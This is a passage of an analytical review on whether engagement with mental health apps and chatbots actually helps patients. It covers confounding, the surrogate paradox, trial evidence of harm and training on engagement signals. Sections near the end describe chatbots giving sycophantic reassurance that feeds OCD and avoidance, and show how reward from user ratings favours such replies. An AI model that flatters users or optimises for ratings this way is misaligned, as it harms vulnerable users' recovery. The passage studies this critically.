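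A correlation this small would fit the trials in which use rose but symptoms did not change. Suppose the whole 0.16 correlation exists because use helps people, and reminders raise use by half a standard deviation, a respectable increase. Symptoms would improve by an extra 0.08 standard deviations, or about 0.4 points on the PHQ-9 if changes in score have a standard deviation of five points. None of those trials was large enough to detect such a small difference reliably.

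### Other reasons for the correlation

Motivation can produce the correlation even if a program is useless. Suppose the lessons have no effect, but 100 highly motivated people finish six lessons each and improve by six points, while 100 less motivated people finish two each and improve by two points. Each extra lesson will then be associated with one extra point of improvement.

Recovery can also lead to use. Someone who starts sleeping better in the second week, for whatever reason, may credit the app and keep using it, while someone who is still too depressed to concentrate gives up. Like motivation, this makes use look more helpful than it is, and Linardon and colleagues acknowledge that it could account for some of their result.

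Persistent symptoms have the opposite effect. If people turn to a chatbot when they are having a bad week, the heaviest users will be those who are doing worst, just as people who take the most painkillers tend to be in the most pain. This can hide a real benefit, or even make a helpful program look harmful.

The correlation between use and improvement can also understate a program's benefit, because some people leave once they have recovered. They appear in the data as light users who improved a great deal, so the correlation may weaken as the program helps more people quickly.

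All of this can happen in the same trial, so the effect of use could be smaller or larger than a correlation of 0.16 implies. Pooling more trials doesn't solve the problem. The results Linardon and colleagues pooled were very consistent across trials, but they would be equally consistent if motivated people did better in every trial.

### Loss to follow-up

Researchers can calculate improvement only for people who answer the later questionnaire. Suppose that 1,000 people start using an app and 250 of them answer at week six. Those 250 improved by five points on average, while the other 750, who weren't asked or didn't reply, improved by one. The study reports an improvement of five points, although the true average is (250 × 5 + 750 × 1) ÷ 1,000, or two points. A bigger study would not correct this error, because with 100,000 users and 25,000 replies in the same pattern, the reported figure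 would still be five.

Missing answers can distort the correlation as well as the average. When the questionnaire appears inside the app, regular users see it routinely, but light users see it only if they happen to come back. The light users who answer may have come back because they were struggling, which would exaggerate the difference in outcomes between light and heavy users. Or they may have liked the app and felt well enough to reply, which would hide the difference.

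### Two studies of Ash

These problems affect the published studies of Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI. The company trained the chatbot's language model on mental health material such as therapy transcripts. Both studies described here include company employees among their authors, and neither had a comparison group.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults who used Ash and scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7. The average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 at the start to 10.8 at week six, when 217 people answered, and 10.2 at week ten, when 159 did. Even on the pessimistic assumption that the 82 people who did not answer at week six had not improved at all, the average fall at that point would have been about 3.4 points instead of 4.7, which is still sizeable. But the study included only people who had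 answered at least one later questionnaire, so the 299 also exclude anyone who tried Ash and never answered again.

The researchers checked whether age, income, other treatment or symptom scores predicted who would skip questionnaires, and found no significant differences. This is somewhat reassuring, but the check can't detect people who stopped answering because they got worse after their last reply, and it doesn't cover those the study excluded for never replying.

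Hull and colleagues conclude that greater engagement went with better outcomes, but their full results are less favourable. They grouped people by how their symptoms and social lives changed over time, and classed 57% as not responding to treatment, 37% as improving and 6% as rapidly improving. They then tested whether people improved more in the fortnights when they used Ash more, measuring use with a score that combined active days, minutes and words.

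Among the non-responders, each standard deviation of extra use was associated with a PHQ-9 change that was 0.82 points worse (confidence interval 0.24 to 1.40). The main text gives figures of −1.30 for the improving group and −2.84 for the rapidly improving group, but these are differences from the non-responders' figure. Adding 0.82 gives each group's own figure, −0.48 and −2.02, where a minus sign means that symptoms fell more with greater use. For anxiety, the same calculation leaves almost no relationship between use and improvement in the improving group.

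The average of the three depression figures, weighted by group size, is about +0.2, which means slightly less improvement with heavier use. This estimate is rough, and the true average could easily be zero, but it doesn't support the idea that using Ash more helped the typical person. The grouping is also a problem, because the researchers first sorted people by how much they improved and then looked for what was associated with improvement within each group.

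Persistent symptoms are a likely explanation for the non-responders' result, since people have more to talk about during a bad fortnight. But the figures would look the same if heavy use had made people worse. The study had no comparison group or random assignment, so its results can't show which explanation is right and are not evidence that Ash did harm.

The other study, *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), looked at daily life among 1,284 new users who answered a short questionnaire at the start and four weeks later. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, sleep quality rose from 4.38 to 5.02, and the number of days a week people left home rose from 4.8 to 5.1. Van Swearingen and colleagues acknowledge that these changes could reflect natural recovery or the tendency of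 extreme scores to move back towards the average.

The Ash paper also acknowledges that its sample favours people who kept using the app. Participants used Ash on an average of 17.7 of the first 28 days, compared with 12.4 days in a random sample of 1,000 other users. This comparison understates the gap, because the random sample included only people who were still using Ash in the fourth week. Anyone who gave up before then is missing from both figures.

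Among those who stayed, people with more active days tended to function better, after adjusting for their starting scores, but the relationship was weak. Ten more active days were associated with life satisfaction 0.27 points higher on the 11-point scale, and no measure of use explained more than about 1.2% of the remaining variation in any measure of functioning. The number of messages people sent was not significantly related to functioning.

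Van Swearingen and colleagues suggest on this basis that apps should encourage people to return regularly rather than to talk at length. That could be good advice, but the data don't establish it. The researchers did not test whether active days predicted functioning better than messages did, and one result can be statistically significant and another not, even when the two hardly differ. People with settled routines may also find it easier to open an app every day and to sleep well.

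### Limbic Care in group therapy

Limbic's observational study had a comparison group, but patients chose their own group. Habicht and colleagues studied 244 patients in group CBT at five services of the National Health Service in England. Therapists offered everyone the Limbic Care app for exercises between sessions. The study compared the 150 patients who took it up with the 94 who used ordinary worksheets.

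The app users' dropout rate was 23 percentage points lower than the other group's, and they attended about 1.7 more sessions. The share who reliably improved was 21 percentage points higher, and the share who recovered was 25 percentage points higher. Reliable improvement meant a drop of at least six points on the PHQ-9 or at least four on the GAD-7. The two groups were similar in age and initial symptoms, and the researchers adjusted for symptom scores, gender and sexual orientation.

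The researchers could not adjust for motivation. A patient who installs an extra app for therapy homework is probably more committed to the therapy than one who declines it, and would probably have attended more sessions even without the app. Timing may also have widened the attendance gap between app users and worksheet users. Therapists introduced the app in the first session, so a patient who quit soon afterwards had little chance to sign up and would count as a worksheet user.

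Dropping out also affects the measured outcome. The researchers measured improvement from each patient's first questionnaire to the last one they completed. Someone who left after two sessions was last measured at that point, while someone who stayed was measured at the end of the course. The group with fewer dropouts therefore had more therapy and more time to improve, whatever the app contributed.

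The same problem affects the comparison among app users. Patients who completed more exercises in the app were more likely to improve reliably (a correlation of 0.22), but exercise count was more strongly correlated with the number of therapy sessions attended (0.46). Someone who stays for the whole course has more weeks to do exercises and also receives more help from the therapist.

Habicht and colleagues called for a randomised trial. The company has since published one, in which symptoms fell no faster with the app than with a workbook. This makes motivation a more plausible explanation for the earlier result but doesn't prove it, because the trial's participants had no therapist. The app may be more useful when a therapist assigns the exercises and asks about them the following week. To test this, researchers would have to assign the app at random within group therapy.

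### Estimating the effect on people who engage

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids the problem of motivation, but it includes people who never used the program, so its average effect may be much smaller than the benefit to those who did. A patient deciding whether to make the effort would reasonably want to know how much the program helps people who use it.

The following invented trial illustrates different ways to answer that question. Researchers offer an app to half the participants and nothing to the rest. In each half, 40% of participants would engage with an app if offered one. These participants are more motivated and would recover faster with or without the app. The figures are average improvements on the PHQ-9.

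| Participants | Without the app | With the app |
|---|---|---|
| Those who would engage (40%) | 4 points | 6 points |
| Those who would not (60%) | 2 points | 2 points |
| Everyone | 2.8 points | 3.6 points |

The app adds two points for people who engage and nothing for anyone else. An intention-to-treat analysis compares the two bottom figures, which differ by 0.8 points. Comparing engaged with unengaged people in the app group gives a difference of four points, half of which is due to motivation.

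A per-protocol analysis excludes people who did not use the program as intended. Here it would compare the engaged app users, who improved by six points, with the entire control group, which improved by 2.8. The resulting difference of 3.2 points overstates the app's effect, because only the app group has lost its less motivated people. The researchers can't identify and exclude similar people in the control group, because nobody there had the app to use.

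A complier average causal effect is the average benefit to people who engage because they receive the program. In the simplest case, the analyst divides the intention-to-treat difference by the share who engaged. Here that is 0.8 ÷ 0.4, which gives the correct answer of 2.0 points. This works because random assignment puts about the same share of people who would engage if offered the program in each half. If the other 60% gain nothing from the offer, the whole difference between the halves must come from the 40% who engage.

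Dividing the average benefit of offering a program by the share of people who engage with it gives the benefit to engaged users only if the offer has no effect on people who don't engage. That is a strong assumption. Suppose the average benefit is 0.8 points and 40% of people reach the threshold for engagement, so the division gives 2.0 points. If the other 60% still gain half a point each, perhaps from reading one lesson, they account for 0.3 of the 0.8 points, and the benefit to engaged users is 0.5 ÷ 0.4, or 1.25 points. The assumption also fails if being offered an app reassures or disappoints people who never open it. The division also requires that nobody in the comparison group can get the app.

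The estimate also depends on the threshold for counting someone as engaged. If the researchers count anyone who finished one lesson, and 80% did, the estimate falls to one point. If they require the full course, and only 20% finished it, the estimate rises to four points, even though people who finished half the course almost certainly gained something. Dividing by a small share also magnifies the uncertainty. When 40% engage, an intention-to-treat interval of 0.2 to 1.4 points becomes 0.5 to 3.5 points.

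Even a correct estimate applies only to people who engage of their own accord when offered the program. A developer can't use it to predict what would happen if reminders got the other 60% to do the lessons, because those people may have different problems or get less out of the exercises.

Researchers seldom account for use when they estimate a program's effect. Elkes, Sin and Cornelius (2024) reviewed 184 articles on trials of self-guided programs, with 43,529 participants. Of these articles, 140 reported some data on use, but only 19 gave an estimate of the program's effect that took use into account. Seventeen of these used a per-protocol analysis, and two calculated a complier average causal effect. Researchers had told participants how much to use the program in only 44 of the 184, so most had no obvious threshold for counting someone as engaged.

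Taking use into account changed the results little. In the 17 trials with per-protocol analyses, the average advantage over the comparison group rose from 0.14 to 0.18 standard deviations, while the number of people analysed fell from 6,005 to 4,966. In the two trials with complier estimates, it rose from 0.16 to 0.19, with a confidence interval that included zero. Excluding people who had used the program too little raised the effect from 0.61 to 0.88 in one trial and lowered it from 0.30 to 0.21 in another.

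Per-protocol analysis can still mislead, despite these averages. Elkes and colleagues warn that it usually introduces bias, and the few researchers who published such an analysis may differ from the many who did not. Still, if low use were the main reason that programs have modest effects, we would expect excluding the people who barely used them to raise the effect considerably.

### Early lessons in the RESiLIENT trial

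The methods above treat use as a single fact about a person, but people change how much they use a program as their symptoms change. In *Smartphone CBT engagement and depressive symptoms*, Luo, Inoue and colleagues (2026) tried to account for this using data from RESiLIENT, a large Japanese trial of smartphone CBT for people with mild depressive symptoms. They looked at the group that received behavioural activation, a part of CBT in which people plan enjoyable activities and carry them out even when they don't feel like it. Of the 327 people assigned to this group, 298 had complete data.

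The app had seven lessons, each meant to take about a week. It also had worksheets for planning and recording activities, and people could fill in as many as they liked. By week six, 31% had finished all seven lessons. The median number of worksheets was 19, but one person had submitted 505.

In an ordinary regression that adjusted for how people differed at the start, each additional lesson completed by week six was associated with an extra improvement of 0.28 points on the PHQ-9. But the adjustment could not account for later changes in symptoms, which may have led people to use the app more or less.

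Statisticians call this time-varying confounding, and adding later symptoms to the regression doesn't fix it. Suppose early lessons make Kenji feel better by week three, and feeling better encourages him to do more lessons. An analyst who ignores his week-three score will credit the later lessons with an improvement that came before them. Comparing Kenji only with people who had the same week-three score leaves out how the early lessons helped him reach that score.

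Luo and colleagues used a method called the g-formula, which deals with this by modelling events in order. They first fitted statistical models to predict each person's symptoms, motivation and life difficulties at week three from their starting characteristics and early use. Another model predicted the final PHQ-9 score from all of these and later use. The researchers then simulated 10,000 people who all followed the same pattern of use, such as many lessons early and few later. In the simulation, early lessons could change week-three symptoms and, through them, final scores, but symptoms could not change how many lessons people did. The researchers repeated the simulation for each pattern to estimate how the same population would have done under each one.

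"Many" lessons meant at least four in the first three weeks and at least three in the next three. By week six, PHQ-9 scores had fallen 1.47 points more among people who did many lessons early and few later than among people who did few throughout (confidence interval 0.53 to 2.52). At week 26 the difference was 1.27 points (0.17 to 2.53). The estimates for people who did few lessons early and many later were somewhat smaller, at 1.07 and 0.86 points, and their intervals included zero.

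Doing many lessons in both periods did not appear to be better than doing many early and few later. This may be because of how the researchers defined the patterns. Anyone who had finished five of the seven lessons by week three had only two left, so they counted as doing few later. The "many, then few" group therefore includes people who worked quickly as well as people who lost interest, and its results don't show that stopping halfway is harmless.

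The pattern for worksheets was different. Compared with people who completed few worksheets, those who completed many in both periods had improved by 1.25 points more at week six (0.44 to 2.17), and those who completed many only in the second period had improved by 1.18 points more. By week 26 there was no clear difference. Luo and colleagues suggest that people who have learned the skill may keep planning activities without recording them in the app. The week-26 analysis may also have missed a difference because it divided the same 298 people into eight patterns instead of four.

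This is better evidence that use helps than a simple correlation, because it partly accounts for motivation and for symptoms during treatment. But the g-formula can adjust only for what researchers have measured and included. People answered the PHQ-9 every week, but the analysis used only the week-three score because the sample was too small for models with more time points. Someone who felt better in the first week and then read four lessons would therefore still count as evidence that early lessons help. The problem is worse for worksheets, because each one records an enjoyable activity, and people do more enjoyable activities when they are less depressed.

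The method also assumes that the models describe the relationships correctly and that any participant could have followed any of the patterns. The researchers ran the analysis after the trial and chose the thresholds themselves, and different thresholds might give different results. The participants were also unusually committed (about 97% answered at week six), so people who download an app on their own may behave differently.

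A fairly simple trial could test directly whether early lessons help. Researchers could give everyone the same seven lessons and randomly assign half the participants to finish four in the first fortnight and the rest to spread them over six weeks. If they do help, the first group should improve sooner and still be ahead at six months.

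## How adherence can rise while patients get worse

A feature that gets patients to do more exercises could leave them worse off, even if patients who do more exercises usually improve more. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. A surrogate is a measure used in place of the outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to collect. The number of completed exercises is a surrogate when a developer uses it to judge an app instead of waiting months for symptom scores.

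Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, defined the paradox as a case where a treatment raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. They showed that this can happen even with surrogates that meet several of the formal criteria statisticians had proposed. Knowing the direction of both effects is therefore not enough to tell whether the treatment helps or harms.

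*Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives an example from cardiology. A drug reduced irregular heartbeats, and people with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, so regulators approved the drug. Later trials found that it raised the risk of cardiac death.

### How the paradox arises

The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele analysed the paradox in 2013. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out three questions he proposed for judging whether a surrogate might mislead. Each question corresponds to a way the paradox can arise.

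The treatment may harm patients in a way that does not involve adherence. For example, frequent reminders might get people to finish more exercises but also disturb their sleep.

A third factor, such as motivation, may cause both adherence and improvement. Pushing someone to do more exercises won't make them more motivated.

Finally, adherence may rise in people whom it does not help. Reminders might mainly get people who are too depressed to benefit from the exercises to do more of them, while the people who do benefit were already doing them all.

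If the extra exercises neither help nor harm, a third factor or a mismatch between people will usually leave outcomes unchanged. For outcomes to get worse, the exercises or the feature must harm someone, or the feature must discourage people who were benefiting. Because a reversal requires one of these additional problems, we should expect it to be rarer than a lack of added benefit.

### An invented example

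Suppose an app for depression adds a counter that shows how many days in a row a patient has done an exercise. Half the patients were already doing many exercises and the other half few. The figures are averages per patient, and improvement is measured in points on a depression scale.

| Patients | Exercises before | Exercises after | Improvement before | Improvement after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
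| More active half | 6 | 6.5 | 6 | 6.2 |
| Less active half | 2 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Everyone | 4 | 6.25 | 4 | 3.6 |

Completion rises by 56%, but average improvement falls from 4 points to 3.6. The developer might expect it to rise to 6.25 points, because in the old version each extra exercise went with one extra point of improvement.

Checking the correlation between completion and improvement again after the launch would not reveal the problem, because patients who do 6.5 exercises in the new version still improve more than those who do 6. To detect the loss, the developer has to compare average improvement between the two versions, ideally with patients randomly assigned to each.

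The less active half of patients did almost nine-tenths of the extra exercises but did not improve more. If each exercise improved every patient's score by one point, the counter should have improved theirs by four. The increase therefore came mainly from patients whom the extra exercises did not help. A third factor, such as motivation, probably also explains much of the original link between exercises completed and improvement.

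But if the extra exercises had been useless to the less active half, those patients would still have improved by 2 points, and the overall average would have been 4.1. They lost a point, so something must have harmed them. Perhaps they used to do two exercises carefully and now rush through six to keep the counter going. The counter would then harm them by lowering the quality of their practice, which a count of exercises doesn't measure.

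All three routes operate in this version of the story, but the figures alone don't prove it. The same figures could arise if each exercise really improved every patient by one point and the counter made the less active half five points worse in some other way.

*On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) notes that the paradox can occur even in randomised trials. A trial can randomise who gets the counter, but patients still choose how many exercises to do. The paper also criticises definitions of the paradox that rely on averages, because averages can hide what happens to individuals. If the less active half had improved by 1.8 points, the overall average would have stayed at 4. A trial would then have found no difference in the average outcome, although half the patients were doing slightly worse.

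### Talk and reassurance instead of practice

Exposure is the part of CBT in which people face what they fear until they learn they can cope with it. Someone who is afraid of lifts might prefer to spend half an hour discussing the fear with a chatbot. The conversation may be comforting, and it adds to the minutes and messages logged, but the person still avoids lifts. If chatting replaces exposure, engagement could rise while the fear persists or grows.

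*Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* offers indirect support for this. The study used one language model to play patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), generalised anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and another, with no special preparation, to play the therapist. The therapist model quickly offered comfort and tips. For example, it told a patient worried about losing their job "but you are not alone" and moved quickly to solutions. No real patients took part, so the idea that such conversations make people worse by displacing exposure is an inference.

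Repeated reassurance could do harm in a similar way. People with OCD often ask others to confirm that nothing terrible has happened, for instance that they locked the door. The answer briefly relieves their anxiety, which makes them more likely to ask again. Psychologists call this negative reinforcement. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* argues that a chatbot fits easily into this cycle because it is fast, patient and agreeable. The paper proposes ways for clinicians to respond, such as monitoring patients' use of AI and gradually reducing reassurance, but nobody has tested them.

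Some patients use chatbots for reassurance. According to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, some people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital reported repeatedly asking chatbots whether bodily symptoms could mean a serious illness. One described asking, when anxious, what enlarged lymph nodes feel like and whether they could be cancer.

Chatbots also tend to supply the reassurance. *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* (Becker's Behavioral Health) describes an audit of nine models using simulated users. Validation and reassurance reinforced the simulated users' vulnerabilities, usually over the course of a conversation rather than through a single bad reply. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same family, so the audit may overstate the problem in current systems. Systems trained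 to please users may be especially prone to this problem.

Reassurance is better supported than most mechanisms because clinicians already understand the reassurance cycle in OCD, and patients and chatbots both behave in ways that would reinforce it. But none of these studies measured whether reassurance from a chatbot made patients' OCD or anxiety worse.

### Rumination, displacement and hurried entries

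Recording one's mood every day might encourage a depressed person to dwell on how bad they feel. The best evidence on this comes from MONARCA, a Danish smartphone system that people with bipolar disorder use to record their symptoms for themselves and their clinicians. Adherence was very high. According to *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder*, patients completed 87% to 95% of their self-assessments. Yet the first randomised trial found no overall benefit, and secondary analyses suggested that the system reduced manic symptoms but might prolong depressive ones.

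*The effect of smartphone based monitoring on illness activity* reports a second randomised trial, which tested a newer version. Patients who used it had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic episodes. They also reported a better quality of life and less stress, so the trial does not show that monitoring made them worse overall.

The increase in depressive episodes is evidence from a randomised trial that a program people used diligently may have harmed them. The trial compared monitoring with no such monitoring, so it can't show whether frequent logging is worse than occasional logging. It also doesn't show that rumination caused the extra episodes, though the researchers see rumination as something future versions should try to reduce.

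Software could also displace human contact or treatment. A lonely person might chat with an app instead of calling a friend, and someone with severe depression might put off seeing a doctor because they feel the app is already treating them. In both cases, the app would record high adherence. In surveys and interviews, some people report withdrawing from others as they use companion chatbots more, but these studies can't show which change caused the other.

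People may hurry through entries just to raise a count, which is plausible but the most speculative of these mechanisms. Entries made without real practice would explain why outcomes stay level. They would make someone worse only if they replaced careful entries, or if the person felt no better after making them and concluded that therapy could not help them.

### Online skills training and self-harm

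The clearest randomised evidence of harm comes from *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), a trial by Gregory Simon and colleagues in *JAMA*. They randomly assigned 18,882 adult outpatients in four American health systems. All had reported thoughts of death or self-harm on more than half the days in the previous two weeks on the PHQ-9.

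The researchers offered one group online training in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), a structured therapy that has reduced repeated self-harm among people who volunteered for research. The program used short videos and homework pages to teach four skills, including paced breathing and acting against an emotional urge. Coaches sent messages to praise visits and remind people who were overdue. Another group was offered care management, in which staff regularly assessed patients' risk and encouraged them to get follow-up care. The researchers never contacted the third group, which continued with usual care.

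Over 18 months, 206 of the 6,227 patients offered skills training harmed themselves, some fatally (about 33 per 1,000), compared with 162 of the 6,187 in usual care (about 26 per 1,000). The rate of self-harm was 1.29 times as high among patients offered skills training (97.5% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.64), so the result only narrowly excludes no effect. Care management made no clear difference.

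Some of the increase might come from better detection. Simon and Shortreed (2021), in *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation*, point out that contact with a program could make people more likely to seek care after harming themselves, or to admit that an injury was deliberate. The researchers therefore ran two further analyses, which they had planned in advance:

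- **Severe cases only.** They counted only self-harm that led to hospital admission or death, since people have less choice about seeking care for a severe injury. The ratio was similar, at 1.34, but the interval (0.94 to 1.91) was wide enough to include no effect.
- **Possible cases added.** They also counted injuries and poisonings that nobody had originally recorded as self-harm. The ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41).

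Detection could therefore explain part of the increase, and these analyses don't settle how much.

The trial is a poor example of high adherence accompanying harm, because few people used the program. Only 39% ever engaged with it, and a single visit or message was enough to count. After three months 12% were still engaged, and after six months 4% were. Engagement lasted much longer in the care management group, where 26% were still engaged after three months, but self-harm did not clearly increase in that group.

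The harm may have come from the invitation rather than from using the program. If it fell entirely on the 39% who engaged, and they began with average risk, their risk would have had to rise by about three-quarters. The invitation could also have affected people who never logged in, for example by suggesting that a few videos were all the help available. Because the trial randomised the offer, it can establish the effect of being offered the program but not the effect of using it.

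The result is also weak evidence about DBT as therapists normally provide it, with individual and group sessions. The editorial that accompanied the trial, quoted in Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022), suggests that the way the programs reached patients may have failed, rather than the therapies themselves.

Kornatska's *Universal DBT intervention in schools* describes a closer parallel to the invented example, a trial of a DBT-based course for young adolescents in Australia called WISE Teens. At the end of the course, pupils who took it had more depression and anxiety than the comparison group, by 0.22 and 0.28 standard deviations. Yet pupils who practised more at home generally had better outcomes. Someone judging the course only by this pattern would have thought it was working. Most of the differences between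 the groups had faded by follow-up, and the researchers did not assign pupils at random, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

### Chatbots and loneliness

A trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI shows the importance of separating the effects of random assignment from correlations with heavy use. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. The participants were members of the general public, not patients.

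People who spent more time with the chatbot ended the study lonelier than people who had started out equally lonely but used it less. They also socialised less with other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Participants chose how long to talk (daily averages ranged from 1 minute to almost 28), so these are correlations. Becoming lonelier may lead people to chat more.

Participants randomly assigned to the engaging voice also talked longer, averaging 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for those assigned to text. After adjusting for how long each person talked, the engaging-voice group ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text group. If the extra time had done much harm, the engaging-voice group should have ended up lonelier.

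That adjustment makes the result harder to interpret because it removes any harm caused by the extra time itself. We can see how voice and text differ for people who use them equally, but not what happens when a design gets people to talk for longer. The voices' advantage also shrank among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text. Since the researchers did not assign heavy use, these patterns could again reflect differences between people.

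The differences between groups were small. On a loneliness scale from 1 to 4, the voice groups differed from the text group by 0.03 to 0.04 points. People assigned to personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they were less dependent on the chatbot.

Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the study as a whole. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain both changes. The trial therefore can't show whether talking to a chatbot displaces human contact.

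### How often patients get worse in online CBT

Some patients would get worse with or without treatment, so deterioration rates need to be compared with those in a control group. On that comparison, internet CBT looks fairly safe. *Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?* pooled individual participant data from trials of unguided courses for depression. The odds of clinically significant deterioration were 38% lower with the course than in the control groups (odds ratio 0.62, confidence interval 0.46 to 0.83).

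This meta-analysis also tested whether people who adhered more were more likely to get worse, and found no association. But the standard error is large enough that greater adherence could be associated with anything from roughly half to double the odds of deterioration.

Other studies report similar figures. *Internet-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Generalized Anxiety Disorder in Nationwide Routine Care* reports that 41 of 1,099 Finnish patients, or 3.7%, got reliably worse. It also cites a meta-analysis across several disorders, in which 5.8% of people having internet CBT got worse, compared with 17.4% of those on waiting lists. In *Effectiveness of Unguided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Subthreshold Social Anxiety Disorder*, 2 of 31 young people who took the course got worse, compared with 9 of 38 in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance.

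The share of patients who get worse depends on how worsening is defined. *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program* counted any rise of at least 30% in depressive symptoms as worsening. By that measure, 13 of 100 people who did the training got worse, compared with 21 of 98 on the waiting list.

*Effects of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy in Routine Care for Adults* gives an average deterioration rate of 2.9%, but fewer than half the studies reported a rate. None examined what predicted deterioration, and people who stopped answering questionnaires because they felt worse may be missing from the figures.

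These results are reassuring about offering a structured course, but they provide much less evidence about the effects of getting people to use it more. They also may not apply to chatbots built on large language models, which don't follow fixed lessons and can respond badly in ways their designers didn't plan.

### Research on chatbot harms

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) covers 119 articles. Much of this work doesn't measure what happens to users. Thirty-two articles were general discussions of possible harms. Another 29 examined chatbots as a source of mental health support, and 18 of these tested how chatbots responded to invented cases or standard prompts. Such tests can show that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but not whether users would follow it.

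Thirty-six articles dealt with dependence on chatbots. More than half measured dependence and mental health at a single point in time, so they can't show which came first. One study that Diel and colleagues cite followed 3,843 adolescents and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but not the reverse. This suggests that distress leads people to rely on chatbots, though it doesn't rule out harm in particular cases.

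The review also covers the trial by Fang and colleagues. Diel and colleagues read the trial as finding that the assigned conditions had no significant effect, but that people who chose to use the chatbot more had a higher risk of problematic use.

Six of the seven articles on so-called AI psychosis, in which chatbots appear to reinforce delusions, were conceptual, and the other tested models on simulated conversations. News reports and lawsuits also describe users who became delusional or killed themselves. These cases are serious enough to investigate, but they can't establish how often chatbots cause such harm, or whether the chatbot caused it in a given case.

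Diel and colleagues found no research on how chatbots' tendency to agree with users affects users' symptoms. Their strongest evidence of harm came from a few experiments in which people who handed mental tasks such as essay writing to a chatbot did worse on later tasks. They looked only for harms, so their review can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good.

### The evidence for a true reversal

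To show a reversal, researchers would need to add something to a program for a randomly chosen group, and find that the group used the program more and did worse as a result. None of the trials of reminders, coaching, app suggestions or conversational formats described earlier found this.

The skills training trial and the second MONARCA trial come closest to showing that raising engagement can make patients worse, because in each, patients randomly assigned to a digital program did worse on one important measure. But both trials tested the effect of providing a program, not of increasing its use. Few patients used the skills training for long, and patients assigned to the MONARCA program also had fewer manic episodes and a better quality of life. Neither program was a chatbot. There is therefore moderate evidence that digital mental health programs can do harm, but only weak evidence that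 raising engagement with an AI care system makes patients worse.

Trials of engagement have also been too small to rule out rare harms. Simon and colleagues planned to recruit 19,500 patients to study self-harm, which they expected in about 3.75% of patients over 18 months. The six-week Limbic Care trial had 540 participants and could easily have missed serious harm to one user in a hundred.

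## What happens when a system is trained or paid for engagement

In the trials described earlier, researchers raised engagement once, with emails, a coach or a conversational format, and then measured the result. A company can keep raising it for years. It can train a model on users' ratings, retain whichever features bring people back, or sell to an insurer that pays according to use. A link between use and recovery may not last when a company keeps trying to increase use.

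Economists call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in the 1970s that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers use them to steer the economy.

Suppose a company could launch any of 100 versions of an app. Each version's engagement score is the sum of two independent parts: its benefit to users and an appeal unrelated to benefit, such as a charming cartoon animal. Appeal varies three times as much as benefit (standard deviations of three points and one point). Versions with higher scores tend to help more, with a correlation of about 0.32. But the top scorer will typically beat the average score by about eight points, and less than one of those points will come from benefit.

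The company has still gained a little. It does worse if its designers learn what raises the score and start making versions more appealing but less beneficial. The original 100 versions involved no such trade-off, so the correlation found among them doesn't reflect it. This is one way the surrogate paradox can arise.

### From a rating to a changed reply

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. After a model has learned from examples of good replies, OpenAI trains it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system scores them using several reward signals, then updates the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. These signals cover correctness, safety and whether users like the reply.

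A user's rating can become a training signal. When someone taps thumbs-up, the company stores the rating with the reply, and training makes similar replies more common. Retention can work the same way if a developer labels a reply as good whenever the user comes back the next day. Neither label records how the user is doing a month later.

Lena, a hypothetical user, has panic disorder and avoids buses. Her exposure task is to ride four stops and stay on even if her heart races. At the bus stop, she writes to her chatbot that her heart is pounding and asks whether she should leave it for today. The chatbot could praise her effort and suggest going home and trying again when she feels calmer. Or it could remind her that a racing heart was expected and ask her to get on, ride the four stops and note what happens.

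The first reply brings relief within a minute, so Lena rates it highly. It also confirms her belief that a pounding heart is a reason to avoid the bus, which will make the next attempt harder. The second reply is unpleasant to read, and its benefit may take weeks to appear. Suppose the training combines Lena's ratings with scores from a grader that follows clinical guidelines, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

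| Reply | Grader's score | Lena's rating | Reward if ratings count for 20% | Reward if ratings count for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go home and rest | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.66 |
| Get on the bus | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

Training favours the reply that supports exposure when ratings count for 20%, but favours the reply that undermines exposure once ratings count for more than half. Replacing ratings with retention might not help, because Lena has a reason to open the app every morning as long as she avoids buses.

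### Experiments with simulated users

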